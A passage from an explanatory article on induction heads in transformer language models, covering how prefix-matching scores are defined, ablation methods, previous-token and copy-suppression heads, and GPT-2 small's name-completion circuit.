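The first three rules differ only by a constant factor, so they rank heads in the same order, but the choice between them matters for cutoffs. A head that scores 0.3 by the first rule puts 60% of its attention on induction targets, while one that scores 0.3 by the second puts 30% there. Results that depend only on proportions, such as the fraction of the total score that Bansal and colleagues found after removing heads, would be the same under any of these three rules. The last two rules can also change the ranking, because they give higher scores to heads that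 attend to one copy more than another.

With two copies, each query position has only one earlier target, so averaging and summing give the same result. The choice of query positions still matters. The template detector in TransformerLens divides by all of a head's attention, including attention in the first copy, where there is nothing to match. On a block shown twice, this detector would give a perfect induction head a score of 0.5, while the formula given earlier for the prefix-matching score would give the same head a 1.

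Hoogland and colleagues avoid the problem by using a single pair of A tokens, but in their sequences the tokens before the two copies of A usually differ, whereas in a repeated block those tokens match. A head that relies on matches of two or three tokens could therefore score well on a repeated block and poorly on their test. Scores from the two tests are not directly comparable, even if both measure attention to B.

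### When prose, formula and code disagree

Code is the best evidence of what someone measured, provided it is the version that produced the published figures. Prose and formulas describe what the researchers intended or believed they had computed, so a mistake in them doesn't make the numbers wrong. Code can also be wrong when its description is right, as in the programmer's script, which had the right label but the wrong target.

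Without the code, readers can sometimes rule out an interpretation using arithmetic. The score of 0.94, for example, could not have come from plain averaging over four copies. A high score for one target also rules out a high score for another, as with the programmer's corrected scores. Moderate scores are less informative. If a head scores 0.4 for one target, it could also score 0.4 for the other, so readers could not tell from the number which target the researchers had used.

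Independent evidence about a head, such as an ablation, can support the label "induction head" even when the definition of the score is wrong. But it doesn't provide the exact score or show whether other heads would have passed under the correct definition. If the code behind a ranking did use the wrong target, the researchers could have missed induction heads that no later test examined.

The published score can be checked directly for the model that Hoogland and colleagues trained. The project's code repository, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Leanring* [sic], comes from Timaeus, the research organization where several of the researchers work. Its README covers the paper's linear regression experiments and has no instructions for the prefix-matching score, but it does point to versions of the language model saved during training. Anyone could run these on sequences of the kind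 described, record the attention from the second A to both the first A and B, and see which curve matches the published one. A researcher who measured only attention to the target in the written definition might find low scores for both induction heads and wrongly conclude that the original result had failed to replicate.

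## Previous-token heads and other parts that induction depends on

Even a correctly coded prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. To test whether a model depends on the head, researchers usually ablate it. The programmer who fixed the off-by-one formula zeroed the outputs of a few heads in GPT-2 small and measured the loss on the second copy of the random block. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, so a loss of $L$ corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-L}$.

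| Heads removed | Loss | Increase | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | – | 49% |
| Five induction heads, layers 5 to 7 | 5.31 | 642.7% | 0.5% |
| Five other heads, layers 8, 9 and 11 | 0.91 | 27.7% | 40% |
| Early heads, layers 0 to 2 | about 4.7 | 553% | 0.9% |

Removing the induction heads raised the loss 23 times as much as removing the later heads. Removing the early heads (last row) raised it 86% as much as removing the induction heads, even though none of the early heads is among the ten with the highest prefix-matching scores. Without the last row, the results would look like strong evidence that the score had found the heads responsible for induction.

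Ablation alone can't distinguish an induction head from a head that feeds it, because the two work in series. If either the previous-token head or the induction head is missing, nothing raises B's logit and the loss goes up. Ranking heads only by how much their removal raises the loss would therefore put both near the top.

### A wrong control or an informative one

The programmer first tried the early heads as a control, then rejected them as "a wrong null" because early layers contain the previous-token heads that induction relies on. This is reasonable for a control meant to test whether removing any five heads would do as much damage, since the two-head account predicts that removing previous-token heads will.

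The replacement control has the opposite problem, because its effect was likely to be small from the start. Layers 8, 9 and 11 come after the induction heads, so removing heads there cannot change where the induction heads attend or what they copy. It also leaves fewer later layers to disturb.

A fairer comparison would use heads from the same layers as the induction heads. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) removes an equal number of randomly chosen heads from each layer. For the programmer's list, that would mean two heads from layer 5, one from layer 6 and two from layer 7. Xu also removes every head in those layers, to see how much damage is possible. This design rules out the explanation that removing any few heads at that depth would do as much damage, but the listed heads could still be feeders, since removing previous-token heads should also do more damage than removing random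 heads from their own layers.

The choice of measure also matters. Xu tests models on 2,000 sequences in which a random pair A B appears once among filler tokens, followed later by a second A, and counts how often the model's top prediction is right. Three unmodified models with about a billion active parameters were right only 1% to 4.8% of the time. The weakest got about 20 sequences right, so even a drop to zero would lower its accuracy by only about one percentage point. The programmer's loss measure could change much more.

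The early-layer result is informative about what induction depends on, but it doesn't single out previous-token heads. Layer 0 also contains a duplicate-token head, which might supply GPT-2's other route to induction. Every later layer reads the early heads' outputs, so setting those outputs to zero can push the residual stream away from the values the later layers learned to use. This would harm predictions unrelated to repetition. Removing the same heads on ordinary text without repeated phrases would give some idea of how much of the 553% is general damage.

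GPT-2 small's most precise previous-token head is L4H11, which is outside layers 0 to 2. Another independent researcher, who studied how such heads work in this model, found that L4H11 gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined. For L3H3, the ratio is only about two to one. By a much looser criterion, 69 of the model's 144 heads are previous-token heads, because on average they attend more to the position one step back than to the position at any other fixed distance.

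According to this researcher, L4H11 gets its precision by combining signals from six weaker previous-token heads in layers 1 to 3. Those heads rely on position information from earlier heads that spread their attention roughly evenly. Removing heads in layers 0 to 2 could therefore break induction two or three steps before the induction head, even though L4H11, which gives the induction head its previous-token information, remains in the model.

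### Removing a head without moving later attention

Olsson and colleagues ablate a head in two ways, and comparing the results can distinguish an induction head from an earlier head it depends on. In a full ablation, they set the head's output to zero and let every later layer recompute its results. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they first run the model normally and save every head's attention weights. They then run it again with the chosen head's output set to zero, but force all heads to use the saved weights.

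A later head's output depends on its attention weights $a_{i,j}$ and the vectors $x_j$ it reads. A full ablation of an earlier head can change both, while a pattern-preserving ablation can change only the vectors.

Suppose that in the sequence a b c d a b c d again, the induction head at the second b puts 90% of its attention on the first c. After a full ablation of the previous-token head, the first c's position no longer carries the information that the token before it was b. The query at the second b therefore has no match, so the attention goes elsewhere and the induction head doesn't copy c. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the saved weights still direct 90% of the attention to the first c's position. The vector there still contains c, so the induction head copies it almost as before.

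| Head removed | Full ablation | Pattern-preserving ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | Induction fails | Induction mostly survives |
| Induction head | Induction fails | Induction fails |

The previous-token head may still cause some loss in the second column, through its direct effect on the logits or through information that the induction head copies along with c. But the gap between the two columns shows how much a head contributes by affecting where later heads attend.

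The programmer's test was a full ablation. With saved attention weights, removing the five induction heads should still cause great damage, while any damage from missing marks should disappear. That result would show that the early heads matter mainly because they influence attention. It wouldn't show that previous-token heads are responsible for that influence, because damage from lost position information would also disappear.

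Olsson and colleagues used pattern-preserving ablations and found that almost all in-context learning in small models without MLPs seemed to come from induction heads. This method hides most of what a previous-token head contributes, so the finding doesn't mean that induction heads could produce in-context learning on their own.

Removing most of the other heads appeared to increase in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues measured by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the context. If a head helps predict these tokens from general knowledge, removing it leaves more for the context to contribute, and the measure goes up. An increase after removing a head therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the head interferes with induction.

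Pattern-preserving ablation is easiest to interpret in models without MLPs. In these models, once the attention weights are fixed, the logits are a sum of contributions from the heads, apart from a rescaling, so removing a head subtracts its terms. An MLP can combine the outputs of two heads in ways that a sum can't describe. Its output might depend on having both heads, or change little when one is removed. Olsson and colleagues therefore treated their evidence for models with MLPs as only suggestive, and they had no ablations for their largest models. They also warn that if two heads do similar work, removing one may have little effect.

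### A token match in the weights

Another way to tell the heads apart is to look for the match in the weights, without removing anything. The vector $x_i$ is the sum of the token's own embedding $e_i$ and whatever earlier heads have added. Writing $u_i$ for the part that earlier heads added, and leaving out MLPs and position information, the strength of a match splits into four terms:

$$x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j=e_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,e_j+e_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,u_j+u_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,e_j+u_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,u_j$$

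The first term compares the two tokens directly. In the second (K-composition), earlier heads supply information to the key. In the third (Q-composition), they supply it to the query, and in the fourth, to both.

The trace that Olsson and colleagues compared with their prefix-matching score measures one part of the second term, the part that runs through previous-token heads. The trace of a matrix equals the sum of its eigenvalues, so they describe it as an eigenvalue measure. A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show why they use it. Suppose that rows stand for the current token and columns for the token named in a mark:

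$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_3=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&0\\0&-1&0\\0&0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

A head with $M_1$ attends to positions marked with the current token, as induction requires, and the trace is 3. A head with $M_2$ also uses the marks, but it attends to positions marked with the wrong token, and the trace is 0. A head with $M_3$ avoids the right positions, and the trace is −3. The entries of all three matrices have the same total size, so a measure of size alone could not distinguish them.

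This measure distinguishes an induction head from the previous-token head that feeds it. It scores the later head and uses the earlier head's attention to the previous token only to decide how much weight the earlier head's matrix gets. First-layer heads get no score because no earlier head can feed them.

The measure covers only one implementation of induction, so a head that performs induction through its query could score near zero. The calculation also ignores MLPs.

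### Building the previous token into the keys

Ablation tests whether a model can do without a part. Olsson and colleagues' experiment with mixed keys, which they call "smeared keys", tests whether supplying the part is enough. They changed each head's key at position $j$ to

$$k_j\leftarrow\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns in training and $\sigma$ converts it into a proportion between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its ordinary key. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is near 0, the key at B's position comes almost entirely from A, while the value there still comes from B. A query for A then matches B's position and the head copies B, all within one layer.

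The improvement in one-layer models is good evidence that they had been held back by the lack of information about the previous token in their keys. The improvement may not all have come from induction, since a head with mixed keys can also detect particular pairs of neighboring tokens. Olsson and colleagues used mixed keys only in models with one or two layers, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions about large models from these results.

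A one-layer model with smeared keys can perform induction without a previous-token head, so a search for one might find nothing. In an ordinary transformer, an earlier head has to carry information about each token to the next position. *1 layer induction heads and some research*, a LessWrong post, examines whether that head must be in a different layer from the induction head. Its author trained three small models on repeating blocks of 16 to 48 tokens. The first had two layers, the second had one layer with two heads in parallel, and the third had one layer with two heads in sequence, so that the second head could read the first head's output.

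The two-layer and sequential models learned induction, but the parallel model didn't. Its induction score stayed near 0.06, although its loss fell from about 5.7 to 2.8. Both of its heads spread their attention over positions roughly one block back, which narrowed down the next token without identifying it. The parallel model did learn to copy the tokens it attended to, which takes only one head, but it couldn't find the right token to copy because that takes two heads in sequence.

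The result shows that the order of the heads matters, with or without the other parts of a full layer between them, though two heads in sequence could be seen as two layers under another name, as the post acknowledges. Corrupting the information going into the keys did more damage than corrupting the information going into the queries or the values, as the usual circuit predicts.

### A position pointer in place of a mark

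In Olsson and colleagues' pointer-arithmetic route for GPT-2, a duplicate-token head supplies the position vector $p_m$ of the current token's earlier copy, at position $m$. The induction head then needs a matrix $R$, part of its QK circuit, for which

$$p_m^{\top}R\,p_n$$

is largest when $n=m+1$. In GPT-2 small, the position vectors lie roughly along a helix, so the same rotation can move any position to the next one. A single matrix can therefore work throughout the text.

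This is Q-composition, and it changes which head an ablation should reveal as the feeder:

| Version | Removing previous-token heads | Removing duplicate-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Usual circuit | Induction fails | Little effect |
| Position pointer | Little effect | Induction fails |
| Smeared keys, one layer | Little effect | Little effect |

These predictions apply to full ablation and to models that use only one version. A model that uses two could lose either feeder and still perform some induction. Pattern-preserving ablation can't separate the first two versions, because both feeders work by changing where the induction head attends, and the saved attention weights preserve both effects. Path patching could separate them by changing only the information that reaches the induction head's queries or only the information that reaches its keys.

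### Which version models use

The primary description of the pointer version is a single paragraph in Olsson and colleagues' paper, which doesn't present the evidence from GPT-2. Many recent open models, including Llama and Qwen, use rotary position embeddings, which add no position vectors to the residual stream for a head to copy. A model might compute positions another way and copy them, but the pointer version is harder to build without those vectors.

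In small models, the evidence favors the version of induction that relies on a previous-token head. When Adam Scherlis replicated Olsson and colleagues' work, he found that K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's QK circuit. The previous-token head moved token information into a separate part of the residual stream, and the induction head's QK circuit converted it back for comparison.

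Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct comparison in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, because their model could have learned either version. They trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs. It received a list of items, each followed by a label, and had to output the label of an item repeated at the end. The model added position vectors to the residual stream, so its first head could have copied a position. Instead, the weights showed that the first head attended to the previous position and the second matched the token the first had retrieved.

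They then analyzed a simplified model and proved that, under certain assumptions, 19 numbers describe all its weights throughout training. Only three of these grew large:

- $\alpha_3$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta_2$ makes the final item attend to the label that has retrieved a matching item.
- $\gamma_3$ outputs that label.

The 19 numbers also include the ones the pointer version would need. $\alpha_1$ makes an item attend to identical items, and $\beta_{10}$ matches a retrieved position to the position of the label that follows it. Together with $\gamma_3$, these two would solve the task, but training didn't develop them. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only the three numbers of the usual circuit to change, the model learned slightly faster.

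One possible reason is that a token always matches itself. In the simplified model, the final item would divide its attention between its earlier copy and its own position, which would weaken the pointer. A previous-token head doesn't have this problem. However, the simplified model is very small and its task is artificial, and GPT-2, which learned from ordinary text, may have learned something different.

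In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found that previous-token heads feed the induction heads through their keys. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines one such connection, from L4H11 to L5H5, which had the highest score in the programmer's corrected ranking.

The researcher who studied L4H11 also changed where it attends. On a prompt that led the model to repeat a string, GPT-2 small predicted "turtle" after "ninja" with 99% probability. The researcher redirected L4H11's attention so that "pirate", instead of "turtle", would be marked as following "ninja", and doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" 65% and "turtle" 26%. This is better evidence than an ablation, because general damage would be unlikely to make the model choose the falsely marked word. The 26% still on "turtle" could come from other previous-token heads or from a different route.

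The same researcher averaged GPT-2 small's position vectors in groups of ten, so that all the positions in a group shared one vector, and the model could still copy a word from earlier in the prompt. A pointer made from those vectors would be the same for every position within a group, so the copying on that prompt probably didn't depend on a first-layer head passing along an exact position. But the model reconstructs position information in its early layers, and a later duplicate-token head might copy that instead.

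GPT-2 may well use both versions. The evidence for the previous-token route is much more detailed, but it doesn't show how much of the model's induction that route explains. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) examines this question.

### When the current token is hidden

In masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one, induction depends on a different set of heads. If "x a y" appears in one place and "x ? y" in another, the model has to find a while the token at the query position is hidden, but unlike the models discussed so far, it can look at tokens on both sides. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, trained small models of this kind without MLPs and found that the models used previous-token heads together with next-token heads, which attend one position to the right.

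These heads write the neighboring tokens into the residual stream at both the hidden position and the position of *a*, and later induction heads compare what was written at the two positions. In the weights, the term in which earlier heads supply both the query and the key contributed most to the match, so these models combine Q-composition with K-composition.

Their ablations also show why the loss from removing a head doesn't measure that head's separate contribution. In one two-layer model, repetition raised the log probability of the correct token by 3.59, making the token about 36 times as likely. Removing the main previous-token head reduced this gain by 2.10, and removing the main next-token head reduced it by 2.11. These reductions add up to 4.21, more than the whole gain, because both ablations weaken the same later copying step and adding them counts some of the damage twice.

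Catruna and Radoi then used prompts in which the two neighbors pointed to different answers. For "x ? y", one earlier passage had a after x but not before y, and another had b before y but not after x. The six models they tested gave a and b nearly equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction toward b, and removing the next-token head shifted it toward a. The direction of the shift shows which neighbor each head had supplied, which an overall rise in loss would not show.

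Removing an induction head that relied on the left neighbor should also shift the prediction toward b, so this test can't tell the two apart without attention scores. In these models, the induction heads put 25% to 70% of their attention on the answer's position, and the next-highest head put about 3% there.

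## Induction heads that signal a repeated name

Even when a score correctly detects a head's induction attention pattern, the head's role can differ from the one its label suggests. The best-studied example is how GPT-2 small completes the earlier sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", with "Mary". Two of the heads that contribute to this answer are induction heads.

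Wang and colleagues measured performance on such sentences by subtracting the logit of the repeated name from the logit of the correct name. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. Working backward from the output, they identified 26 of the model's 144 heads that produce 87% of this difference by themselves.

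### The circuit from "John" to "Mary"

The main heads fall into six classes:

| Class | Heads | Query position | Target position | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" | First "John" | Mark "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L3H0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal the repetition |
| Induction | L5H5, L6H9 | Second "John" | "went" | Signal the repetition |
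| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower "Mary" |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. The S-inhibition heads pick up the repetition signal and add it to the name movers' queries, which makes them attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The other 11 heads are three weaker duplicate-token and induction heads and eight backup name movers, which copy the right name mainly when the regular name movers are missing.

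L5H5 and L6H9 pass the test on random tokens. Wang and colleagues found that both rank among the five heads with the highest induction scores and among the 20 that contribute most to the next token. Using path patching, they linked the two heads' keys to previous-token heads but found no head that significantly affected their queries, so there is no sign of the position-pointer route in these sentences.

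### A position signal or a copied token

L5H5 and L6H9 write their output at the second "John", where the model is predicting the next token, "gave". Copying "went" there can't directly affect the prediction after the final "to". The two heads influence the answer only because the S-inhibition heads move information from the second "John" to the final "to".

To find out what this information is, Wang and colleagues patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. Putting random names in the same places changed which name was repeated, but not where it first occurred. Swapping the first two names, as in "When John and Mary went", did the opposite. The results roughly fitted

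$$\text{logit difference}\approx 2.31\,P+0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one. $T$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Position therefore mattered more than twice as much as the name. When only the position changed, the difference fell to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John".

They then patched the duplicate-token and induction heads together. Changing the position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, and changing only the names had less than 8%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the induction heads function differently here than originally described.

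The circuit needs both its induction heads and its duplicate-token heads. Its 26 heads alone gave a logit difference of about 3.1. Removing the four induction heads (L5H5, L6H9 and two weaker ones) lowered this to 0.97, and removing the three duplicate-token heads instead lowered it to 0.60. Restoring only L5H5 after the first removal brought the difference back to 2.12. Someone who saw that result next to L5H5's high induction score might easily conclude that the model finds "Mary" by induction.

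In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's output into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. The three components in layer 5 that mattered most for the answer all responded to a repeated name that had earlier come just before or just after "and". Wang and colleagues had instead expected the position signal to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of John.

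Kissane and colleagues tested this idea without the autoencoder. They patched the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" from sentences with different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions. As long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained, relative to setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

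Ordinary copying may be a simpler explanation for the result. The token after "John" is "and" if John is the first of the two names, and usually a verb such as "went" if he is the second. An induction head that just copies this token would therefore also indicate which side of "and" the name was on. Wang and colleagues' swap changes this token and their random names don't, so their test can't distinguish a position signal from an ordinary copy. In that case, later heads may use the copied token to avoid a name instead of predicting the next token.

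The test on random tokens also doesn't show a difference between L5H5 and L5H1. L5H1 scored 0.856 in the programmer's corrected ranking but is not among the 26 heads. Kissane and colleagues found that L5H1 mostly needs a match of at least two tokens. Its induction score was below 0.3 for one matching token and above 0.7 for longer matches, while L5H5 scored 0.7 with just one. They also took real text with longer matches and replaced a token so that only one token still matched. L5H1's score dropped from 0.55 to 0.05, but L5H5 still scored 0.43.

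In the sentence about Mary and John, the first "John" follows "and" while the second follows a comma, so the match is only one token long. This may be why L5H1 is not part of the circuit. In a repeated block, almost every token has a long match, and both heads score high.

### Name movers that pass both tests

The name movers L9H6 and L9H9 also look like induction heads on random tokens. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that they rank in the top 10% of GPT-2 small's heads on both prefix matching and copying, as do L5H5 and L6H9. All four are therefore induction heads by the behavioral definition.

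In the sentence itself, the final "to" has an earlier copy in "went to the store", so a head performing induction there should attend to "the". The name movers instead put an average of 59% of their attention on the correct name. They also write directly to the output, while L5H5 and L6H9 affect the answer through two further sets of heads.

Adding a copying test doesn't separate the two groups, because name movers copy. Wang and colleagues simulated what each name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

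This kind of overlap is probably common. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten autoencoder components most closely tied to each head in GPT-2 small and found only 14 heads whose components were all closely related. Based on human judgment of the components, they estimate that about 90% of the heads have at least two roles. For example, L10H2 helps copy digits from earlier in a text and also helps complete web addresses. The evidence for this example doesn't depend on that judgment, because removing L10H2 hurt performance on each task more than removing any other head in its layer.

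### Heads that lower the token they attend to

The sixth head in the programmer's ranking was L10H7, with 54.5% of its attention on the induction target. Unlike the heads above it, L10H7 makes that token less likely.

Researchers found such heads in two settings and gave them different names. Wang and colleagues called L10H7 and L11H10 negative name movers because they attend to names and lower those names' logits, and suggested that this might protect the model from confident mistakes. Olsson and colleagues had earlier found heads that attend to the induction target on repeated random tokens and lower its logit. Later papers call these anti-induction heads.

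In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explained both as one mechanism. When earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, a copy-suppression head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

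They tested this account of L10H7 in three ways:

- **What it writes:** They used the weights to compute the head's effect on every logit if it attended to a single token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten that the head lowered most. In web text, this was true in 78.24% of the cases where a token received more than 10% of the head's attention.
- **Where it attends:** They gave the head a query that represented a predicted token and compared it with keys for the whole vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the same token. When the query represented a token in the text instead of a prediction, identical tokens matched much less reliably.
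- **How much this explains:** They removed everything the head does except copy suppression. It could act only on the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and could only lower their logits.

For the third test, they measured how far the model's predictions moved, using a standard distance between probability distributions called KL divergence. With $D_{\text{kept}}$ for the change when only copy suppression remained and $D_{\text{removed}}$ for the change when they replaced the head's direct effect with an average, the share explained was

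$$1-\frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{removed}}}=76.9\%$$

This share depends on the measure, and it falls to 45% when computed from the absolute change in loss. Many other heads in the last three layers also score above 50% on the KL measure, although none scores as high as L10H7. The tests of what L10H7 writes and where it attends are more specific to copy suppression.

The mechanism also explains L10H7's high prefix-matching score. In the sequence a b c d a b c d, the induction heads in layers 5 to 7 have already strengthened the prediction of c by the time L10H7 processes the second b. L10H7 matches this prediction to the first c and attends there. An induction head would attend to the same token, but L10H7's query represents the predicted token c instead of the current token b. If this is right, removing the earlier induction heads should lower L10H7's prefix-matching score.

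McDougall and colleagues compared heads from several families, including the open Pythia models, to see whether the two names describe the same heads in other models. Heads that suppressed the right name in sentences like the one about Mary also tended to suppress the next token in repeated random sequences. The effects were weaker in Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and some heads there suppressed copying in ordinary text but not in the random sequences. The evidence for a single explanation is therefore strongest for L10H7.

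Some researchers have given L10H7 a third label, "factual recall head", in work on prompts that contain false statements. The model can either repeat the false statement or recall the fact, and the label refers to heads that favor the fact. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) considers whether such heads suppress copying in general. If so, they should also make the model less likely to repeat a true statement from the prompt.

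A negative head can lower a wrong answer instead of the right one. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports a head in the larger GPT-2 Medium that attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and makes that name less likely. This head contributed more to the model's preference for the right name than any other head.

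Suppression can also develop later than copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found in *Copying Before Suppression* that Pythia models prefer the repeated name early in training. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name 31.7% of the time. Heads that copied the repeated name were already active, but the head that later suppresses it gave the second mention less than 1% of its attention. Disrupting the model's state at the second mention improved the logit difference by about 0.9 at that stage and worsened it by 4.1 at the end of training.

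These heads make ablations harder to interpret. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Backup name movers replaced part of the lost output, and the negative heads had less copying to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation to L10H7 and L11H10.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) weakened the signal gradually instead of removing it all at once. Seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit changed their contribution in proportion to the signal, and all seven worked against it. So these heads already opposed the signal before the ablation, which only weakened their opposition. A small drop after removing a head is therefore poor evidence that the head did little.

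### When both names occur twice

If the model simply ruled out any repeated name, it should fail when both names are repeated. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the sentence. In another version they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary occurred three times. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" on average, but less strongly:

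| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The numbers are logit differences. The original circuit does better than the full model on the new sentences, which is suspicious because the circuit is meant to explain that model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with averages, including the connections that would carry information about a second "Mary" to the duplicate-token and induction heads. Those heads receive only the information that "John" is repeated, so the S-inhibition heads always suppress "John", the incorrect answer.

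Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuits again using the new sentences, and found the same 26 heads with the same functions, plus ten connections for each extra mention of Mary. The signal from the duplicate-token and induction heads helps the model answer correctly when it comes from the second "John", but the same kind of signal at the second "Mary" makes the S-inhibition heads suppress the right name.

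The two induction heads, L5H5 and L6H9, also behaved differently in the full model. L5H5 attended about equally to the induction targets for the two names, while L6H9 strongly favored the target for "John". Their scores on repeated random tokens don't show this difference, since both are close to 0.9.

The previous-token heads also differed. L4H11 attended to both names similarly, but L2H2 attended much more to whichever came first. The model also did better when Mary came first, so Nainani and colleagues think L2H2 may help determine which name the model suppresses. The evidence is mainly the head's attention pattern, which doesn't show that it has this effect.

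### The same heads with different inputs and uses

Even the order of the names in the original sentences affects how the circuit works. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by finding the earlier outputs that caused each head to attend where it did. GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two groups, one for each order of the names. Pythia-160M's circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence instead.

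The name mover L9H9 appeared in both of GPT-2 small's groups but received very different signals. When the right name came second, four heads marked it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, L9H9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues consider these automatic descriptions suggestive, not conclusive, but the signals differ regardless of how they are described.

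In a different task, Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" and asked for the color of the pencil. Duplicate-token and induction heads attended from the second "pencil" to the first or to the token after it, much as they do with names. The repetition helped later heads find the color to copy, whereas with names it steers them away from the repeated name. Of the 32 most important heads for the color task, 25 were also among the most important for the name task.

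## Heads that copy by meaning rather than by exact token

An induction head, as described so far, needs an earlier copy of the current token. Olsson and colleagues suspected that in large models the same heads also do fuzzy copying, which means matching or copying something similar in meaning, sound or role instead of the identical token. Such a head would complete patterns of the form $[A^*][B^*]\ldots[A]\to[B]$, where $A^*$ resembles A and $B^*$ resembles B. If a text contains "the cat sleeps" and later "le chat", for example, the head would match "chat" with "cat", attend to "sleeps" and promote "dort".

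The standard test doesn't distinguish heads that match by meaning from heads that match exact tokens. In a repeated block of random tokens, the closest match for a token is nearly always its own earlier copy, so both kinds of head usually attend to the same place.

### Three heads from one model

Olsson and colleagues illustrated their hypothesis with three heads from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. These are their scores on random tokens:

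| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copying head's behavior matches its scores. When a passage from Harry Potter appears twice, the head attends to the first copy and promotes the token that comes next.

When the same text appears in English, French and German, the translation head similarly attends to the word in the earlier version whose translation should come next. In a plot of attention weights, the usual diagonal stripe is irregular because the languages differ in word order and in how many tokens each word takes.

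To test the pattern-matching head, Olsson and colleagues wrote lines that each followed one of four templates, such as a month and then an animal. Each line ended with a colon and a number that labeled its template. To predict the number for "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line with "April fish", which follows the same template, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but follows a different one. On similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention from the colons went to the correct positions.

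Their table lists this head in layer 8, but their text gives layer 26. If the text is right and the table describes another head, the scores of 0.69 and 0.94 may not belong to the head in the example.

The literal copying head has the lowest prefix-matching score of the three, so a researcher who ranked heads by that score alone might mistake both of the more abstract heads for the model's best literal copiers.

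Olsson and colleagues offer two explanations for why one head copies both literally and by meaning. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general rule, just as repeating an English sentence is translating it from English into English. Or the head may copy literally when it reads the tokens directly, and more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers, where "cat" and the French "chat" may have similar vectors. The researchers could not reverse-engineer the heads to test these explanations, and they present the examples as anecdotes.

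The trace of $M$, the weight-based measure described earlier, can't settle the question either, because a tendency to match "chat" with "cat" would appear in the off-diagonal entries, which the trace leaves out. Two heads could have the same trace even if only one of them matched words across languages.

Small models can show some fuzziness too. In Adam Scherlis's two-layer models, the induction head's OV circuit also promoted tokens similar in meaning to the one it attended to. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer circuit can be fuzzy in another way, by giving partial weight to earlier contexts that share only some of the preceding tokens. Trained models relied on this partial matching when their input had no start token. The matching tokens are still identical, so this fuzziness doesn't involve meaning.

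### What a low copying score can mean

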